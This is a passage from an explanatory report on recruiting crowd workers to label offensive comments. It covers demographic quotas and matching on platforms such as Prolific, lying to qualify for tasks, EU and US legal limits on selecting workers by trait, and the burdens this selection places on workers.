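If presentation changes how much workers draw on their background, a requester can't measure population bias once and assume it will stay the same when the task changes. In the plain task, replacing workers who lack relevant experience with workers who have it would raise the average rating by 0.20 points. After the interview, the same replacement would raise it by only 0.08. With 104 workers, that 0.12-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the ratings alone are weak evidence that population bias and presentation bias interact.

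In *ModelCitizens*, which has many more labels, adding a conversation to the posts reduced disagreement between members and non-members for posts about Asian and Black people, and increased it for the other six groups. However, the workers rated the posts alone first, and those ratings may have influenced their later ones.

The interview may also have introduced its own presentation bias. The researchers checked 12 of the accounts the language model wrote, and five included something the worker's answers didn't support. Some workers may have been guided by the model's version of their experience. The interview group also knew that the study was about lived experience, which could have encouraged them to find more harm. Since the researchers picked posts that people were likely to read differently, they expect smaller effects on ordinary material. They didn't train a model on the labels.

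The interview lengthened the median session from 44 to 51 minutes. At the study's rates of 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, this added roughly $2 to $2.50 per worker. The cost per label would fall if the same worker went on to rate hundreds of posts.

### A hearing or a verdict

Matching workers to items by identity can seem to assume that members of a group agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that even comparing members with non-members hides differences among the members' views. It predicted that people within a community would agree little about text containing slurs. The label comparisons described earlier also found far more variation within groups than between them.

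Small panels make this problem worse. If 60% of a group's members find a post harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen members will call it harmless 35% of the time. A requester who treats that verdict as the group's view will be wrong about the group because of as few as two people's opinions.

Defenders of matching can reply that its purpose is to include the group's views, even if its members disagree with each other. Without matching, a comment often gets no rating from the group. Goyal and colleagues put African Americans at 13.4% of the US population and LGBTQ people at 4.5%. If five workers were drawn at random from that population for each comment, 49% of the comments would have no African American rater and 79% would have no LGBTQ rater.

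Correcting the model later may not make up for views missing from its training data. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, three such corrections failed to restore accuracy on contested posts. The paper concludes that improvement requires better representation when the labels are collected. The failures are a reason to try better representation, but they don't show that it would work.

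The reply is persuasive as long as the requester keeps the groups' labels separate. Goyal and colleagues recommend using identity pools to check whether groups disagree about a comment, which takes each group's view into account without letting any one group decide the label. Elsewhere in the same paper, they argue that the people a comment targets should determine the correct label. Suvarna and colleagues also let group members decide the label when they train and test their models on members' ratings alone.

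A site may reasonably let the targeted group decide how to label a comment. That group then becomes the target population, and three of its members are a very small sample. The requester also needs a rule for comments about several groups. Goyal and colleagues leave open what to do when different pools disagree.

Matching is also hard on the workers, because it sends them abuse about their own groups. Goyal and colleagues limited comments that software had rated as probably toxic to 30% of the total, and the *ALTO* team trained its workers to cope with distressing material.

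### Routing against weighting

None of these trials compared routing with weighting at equal cost. In the invented news site example, the result would depend on the price of older workers' labels. Suppose labels cost $1 each and the site has $1,000. If it accepts any worker, its 1,000 lopsided labels are worth only 640 balanced ones after weighting, as calculated earlier. To get 640 balanced labels, it would need 320 from each age group. The younger workers' labels would cost $320, leaving $680 for the older workers' labels, or about $2.13 each. Routing is therefore the better buy if the site can get enough labels from older workers for less than that.

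A fair trial would divide the budget equally between the two methods, use the same comments and the same screen for both, and train a model on each set of labels. It would test both models against the judgements of readers recruited separately from the workers. Neither Goyal et al. nor Suvarna et al. had such a benchmark. Without one, the site could learn what older workers cost, but not whether the people who answer an offer aimed at older workers judge comments as its older readers do.

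## What platforms, laws and workers allow

Commercial platforms now give requesters considerable control over who takes a job, but still little over who judges which item. The news site can use a platform's ordinary settings to get half of its labels from older workers, but it would need separate software to decide, comment by comment, which worker to ask next. Hettiachchi and colleagues found in 2021 that platforms did not support the complex assignment methods in the research literature. Researchers who wanted to test one usually recruited workers on a platform and ran the task on their own web pages.

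### Filters and quotas

Prolific had more than 100 demographic filters at the time of the 2021 survey and now has several hundred, covering traits such as politics, religion and sexual orientation. Workers report most of these traits themselves. Only age and country of residence are compulsory, and Prolific checks both. A filter on any other trait misses everyone who left that question blank. Prolific tells requesters to expect 40–50% of eligible workers to respond, so a requester who needs 300 older workers would need 600 to 750 who match the filter.

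Requesters can also set quotas, which reserve places for each group. According to Prolific's *How do I balance my sample within demographics?*, a quota can cover up to 75 groups, and each worker can take part only once. If the requester rejects someone's work, the place goes to another worker from the same group. This would have kept the country samples equal in size after the attention checks in Posch and colleagues' survey.

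CloudResearch runs a similar platform, Connect, which recruits in six English-speaking countries. CloudResearch's *Participant Targeting* describes a template that matches the US census on age, race, ethnicity and gender, though the company does not call the result representative. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), that platform has closed, and its workers are also no longer available through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, Amazon's services for labelling data and for human review of model output.

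### How a census quota fills

Prolific offers census-matched samples only for the UK and the US, with a minimum of 300 people. The standard version combines five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes, which makes 50 subgroups. Prolific gives every subgroup one place and divides the rest in proportion to the population. Workers then fill each subgroup's places on a first-come, first-served basis.

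Giving every subgroup a place ensures that rare combinations of traits appear, but it distorts small samples. Taken literally, the rule gives a subgroup with population share p this share of a sample of N people:

sample share = [1 + (N − 50) × p] ÷ N

In a Prolific sample of 300, a subgroup with 15% of the population gets about 13% of the places, and one with 0.2% gets one or two people, though its proportional share would be 0.6. In a sample of 4,500, the current maximum for the United States, both subgroups' shares nearly match their shares of the population. Prolific warns that a single person may represent an entire subgroup. The top age bracket is 55 and over, so people in their late fifties could fill all of its places.

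Samples usually take two to four days to fill. If places are still open after 48 hours, the requester can drop their age limits, so that a place reserved for an Asian woman in one age bracket goes to an Asian woman of any age. Prolific may also move some places to another sex or ethnic group. It measures the result with this formula:

accuracy = requirements met ÷ requirements that could have been met

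Prolific reports that accuracy is usually 95% or higher, but a sample can reach that figure while missing an entire group. Suppose 30 of 300 places are for people aged 55 and over from ethnic minorities, but nobody in that group takes them and younger people of the same sex and ethnicity fill them instead. Those 30 people each meet two of their three requirements, so the sample meets 870 of 900 requirements. Its accuracy is 97%, although it contains no ethnic minority workers aged 55 or over.

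Connect relaxes its quotas by admitting people who match two out of three, which CloudResearch warns can overfill the groups that are easiest to reach. Even when every quota fills, some combinations of traits can be missing. *Census representative quotas*, a guide from the survey-respondent supplier Cint, describes quotas that control each trait separately. A pool of fifty younger women and fifty older men would satisfy separate quotas for age and sex but include no older women.

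These census quotas also leave out the beliefs that best predicted offensiveness ratings in Sap and colleagues' study. Prolific's political samples, which balance party affiliation along with age and sex, come closer to covering those beliefs, so they may suit a job about offensive comments better than the standard sample.

### Matching workers to items

Prolific also has a labelling tool, which, according to its *Working with Batches*, divides the requester's items into groups, either at random or by criteria the requester sets. Each worker labels one group at a time, and the requester decides in advance how many workers should label each item. If each worker takes only one group and the groups are equal in size, a quota on workers is also a quota on labels, so a few busy workers can't produce most of the labels.

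The guide describes no way to match items to workers' traits, but the news site can work around this by posting the job twice. One posting would ask for one label per comment from workers aged 55 and over, and the other for two labels per comment from younger workers. A single posting with a quota of half older workers would leave about one comment in eight without an older worker's label (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). The site could also sort its comments by the group they mention and post each set to members of that group, but it would have to sort them before the job starts, so the assignment couldn't respond to labels as they come in.

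The tool's settings can introduce presentation bias. Everyone who labels a group of comments sees the same neighbouring comments. To vary the neighbours, the site might post the comments as three separate jobs, with one label per comment in each. The tool also switches by default from buttons or checkboxes to a drop-down list when a question has five or more options. If a requester adds "can't tell" as a fifth option and the labels change, the drop-down list could have caused the change.

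Requesters who want more control can send Prolific's workers to outside software. The labelling program Potato is one option, and its *Task Assignment* lists eight strategies. One falls back on random choice, another collects more labels for items on which workers disagree, and a third uses active learning. A fourth lets the requester list which workers may label which items. A requester could export workers' traits from Prolific and use these lists to assign items by trait. Requesters can therefore use some of the methods in the 2021 survey, but they have to set up and run them themselves.

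### False answers to qualify

Reserving paid places for a group gives outsiders a reason to claim membership. *Lie for a Dime*, a study of such claims, found that a large proportion of responses can be deceptive when researchers recruit from rare populations. Some studies state who is eligible, and in others people can work it out after being turned away.

Rarity matters because even a small proportion of liars in a large population can outnumber the honest members of a small group. If a share p of workers belong to the group and a share f of the rest falsely claim to, then:

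share of qualifiers who are lying = (1 − p) × f ÷ [p + (1 − p) × f]

The table assumes that 3% of outsiders lie and that all members of the group answer honestly.

| Group's share of workers | Share of qualifiers who are lying |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 2% | 60% |

False claims also make groups look more alike. Suppose members of the 2% group would call 50% of the comments offensive and everyone else would call 30% offensive. If 60% of the panel are outsiders, the panel will call only 38% offensive, and the requester may conclude that the group's views barely differ from other people's.

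Prolific makes lying harder by collecting most traits in advance and hiding each job's filters. Workers can delete a profile answer, but can't enter a new one until their current studies have finished. For traits the profile doesn't cover, Prolific advises requesters to mix the real question with decoys, such as whether the worker owns a poodle. Requesters can also automatically block people who fail the screening from retaking it, as Prolific's *Finding the right participants* explains.

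None of this proves that an answer is true, and workers who contradict themselves aren't always lying. Prolific's *My participants don't match the prescreening I selected* recommends asking the worker first, since people misread questions and their circumstances change. It tells requesters to reject work for inconsistent answers only if their question exactly matches the one in the profile, because different wording may produce a different answer.

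### Sensitive data in Europe

A requester needs a lawful way to collect workers' traits and a lawful reason to offer or refuse work because of them. Selecting workers by trait is easier to justify for a research quota than for a job reserved for one group, because a quota lets people of every background take part until their group's places are full. The distinction isn't sharp, because a full quota also turns people away for their traits, and a labelling task may be paid work even if the requester calls it research.

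Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research under laws that provide safeguards. Age and sex are not on the list, so the news site can balance its pool by age more easily than by ethnicity.

Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if workers lose income by withholding personal information. Kauffman, who relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, rejects the idea that workers simply chose to accept low pay and writes that she had "no meaningful choice". A worker in that position may not feel free to refuse to disclose personal information either.

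Article 7 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), bars the automated systems that platforms use to manage paid work from processing personal data "to infer" workers' ethnic origin, politics, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other traits. A platform that guessed workers' ethnicity from their writing to fill a quota would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a quota based on what workers report themselves, since the system would not be inferring anything. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) notes that most of the rules on automated management apply to workers whatever their contract, including the self-employed. It is also unclear whether answering paid research surveys counts as platform work.

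*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that workers also gain rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. These rights may conflict with the practice of hiding filters, which makes it harder for workers to lie about meeting the criteria but also harder for them to challenge their exclusion.

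Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having implemented the directive. In the other countries, workers generally can't enforce it against a private platform until national law implements it. The GDPR, however, already applies throughout the EU.

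The AI Act gives developers a reason to collect more data about people. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their training data for bias and ensure that it sufficiently represents the people on whom the system will be used. The article doesn't specify whether the workers who label the data must be representative too.

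Article 10 also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It is unclear how far this extends to data about workers, and the news site's filter would probably not count as high-risk in any case. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and delaying the high-risk rules, so requesters should check the current text before relying on it.

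Even when data is collected lawfully, a requester can't freely assign work by trait. EU equality law restricts discrimination in access to work, including self-employment, with narrow exceptions for jobs that genuinely require a particular trait. A requester might argue that judging attacks on gay people is such a job, but that argument would be weaker for labelling photographs of dogs.

### Race and contracts in the United States

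In the United States, the most direct obstacle to assigning work by race is a civil rights statute, 42 U.S.C. 1981, which gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as White citizens. The statute applies to private companies, protects people of every race, and covers independent contractors as well as employees. It does not cover discrimination by age, sex or politics.

In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated the statute. A job that pays only Black workers to judge comments about Black people looks vulnerable to the same challenge. The requester could argue that it is buying a perspective rather than favouring a race. In 2012, a federal trial court held that free speech protected a television producer's casting decisions from a claim under the same statute, but a court might not see choosing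 labellers as similar to casting a show.

A census quota is easier to defend because it doesn't close the job to any race. But once the places for White workers are full, the requester must turn away the next White applicant because of race, and the statute has no explicit exception for research. Goyal and colleagues and Suvarna and colleagues show that requesters recruit by race, but neither paper shows that a court would approve of it.

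### What selection costs workers

Some workers would benefit if platforms distributed jobs differently. In *The platform belongs to those who work on it!*, Rozas, Saldivar and Zelickson (2021) studied Amara On Demand, a non-profit service with more than 900 paid subtitlers and translators. Drawing on interviews, focus groups and observation, they worked with members to design three alternatives to first come, first served: taking turns, allocation by reputation and allocation by content. They argue that first come, first served forces people to watch constantly for new work and disadvantages those with poor internet connections or in distant time zones. A quota helps latecomers somewhat, but only those in groups whose quotas are not yet full.

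Workers from groups with plenty of available workers lose jobs when they are screened out. Prolific requires a payment of at least £0.10 for a screening of up to a minute, or £6 an hour if it takes the full minute, but this doesn't replace the income from the main task. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 study by Berg in which workers spent 18 minutes on unpaid activities, such as searching for tasks, for every hour of paid work. At $10 per paid hour, they would earn about $7.70 an hour once unpaid time is counted. Turning more people away would probably increase the time workers spend searching.

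Workers can have good reasons to leave personal questions blank. An answer can disqualify them from jobs as well as qualify them, and they can't see which filters a requester has used. A combination of traits may also identify someone, as it did for some workers in Orlikowski and colleagues' data. Denton and colleagues suggest that developers consider releasing each worker's labels but publishing demographics only as totals. This protects privacy, but readers can't compare the labels of different groups.

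Routing abusive comments to the people they attack can also give those people more of the unpleasant work. Suppose 10% of the news site's comments attack gay people, 5% of its labels come from gay workers, and each comment gets three labels. Gay workers then supply 15 labels for every 100 comments. If each of the ten attacks must have a label from a gay worker, two-thirds of those workers' labels will be on attacks against their own group, compared with a tenth under random assignment. The site could cap each person's share of such comments, but it would then need more gay workers or leave some attacks without a gay worker's label.

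Workers recruited for their own views may also set those views aside. Denton and colleagues cite Miceli and colleagues (2020), who found that workers tend to see requesters as better informed and try to judge ambiguous cases from the requester's standpoint. Denton and colleagues advise requesters to decide whether they want workers' own judgements. A dataset meant to record how a company's written rules apply may not need them, and a representative pool of workers matters less for such a dataset.

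Requesters can also recruit workers by experience. Denton and colleagues point out that relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines, and cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which the judgements of feminist and antiracist activists improved hate speech models. A requester who asks about activism doesn't have to select by race or sex, but the answers can reveal political opinions, which are sensitive data under the GDPR. Workers can also lie about their experience.

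### The case for asking

The strongest reason for collecting workers' traits is that requesters can't measure or correct population bias without them. Weights and quotas both depend on knowing which group a worker belongs to. Denton and colleagues have concerns about how workers are treated, but they consider it critical to account for skews in the pool, and they recommend platforms that let requesters select workers by social and demographic traits.

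But a requester can detect a serious population bias without requiring every worker to disclose their politics. Suppose the news site's readers are evenly divided between liberals and conservatives, whose rates of calling comments offensive differ by 20 points. Self-described liberals supply 70% of the labels, self-described conservatives supply 20%, and workers who did not answer supply the other 10%. Conservatives therefore supply between 20% and 30% of the labels, so the population bias is between four and six points, provided that the workers who did not answer judge like others who share their politics.

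The site could also start with a few hundred volunteers who agree to report the trait and label a sample of the comments. If this test is precise enough and shows almost no difference between the groups' labels, the site has little reason to ask its other workers about the trait.
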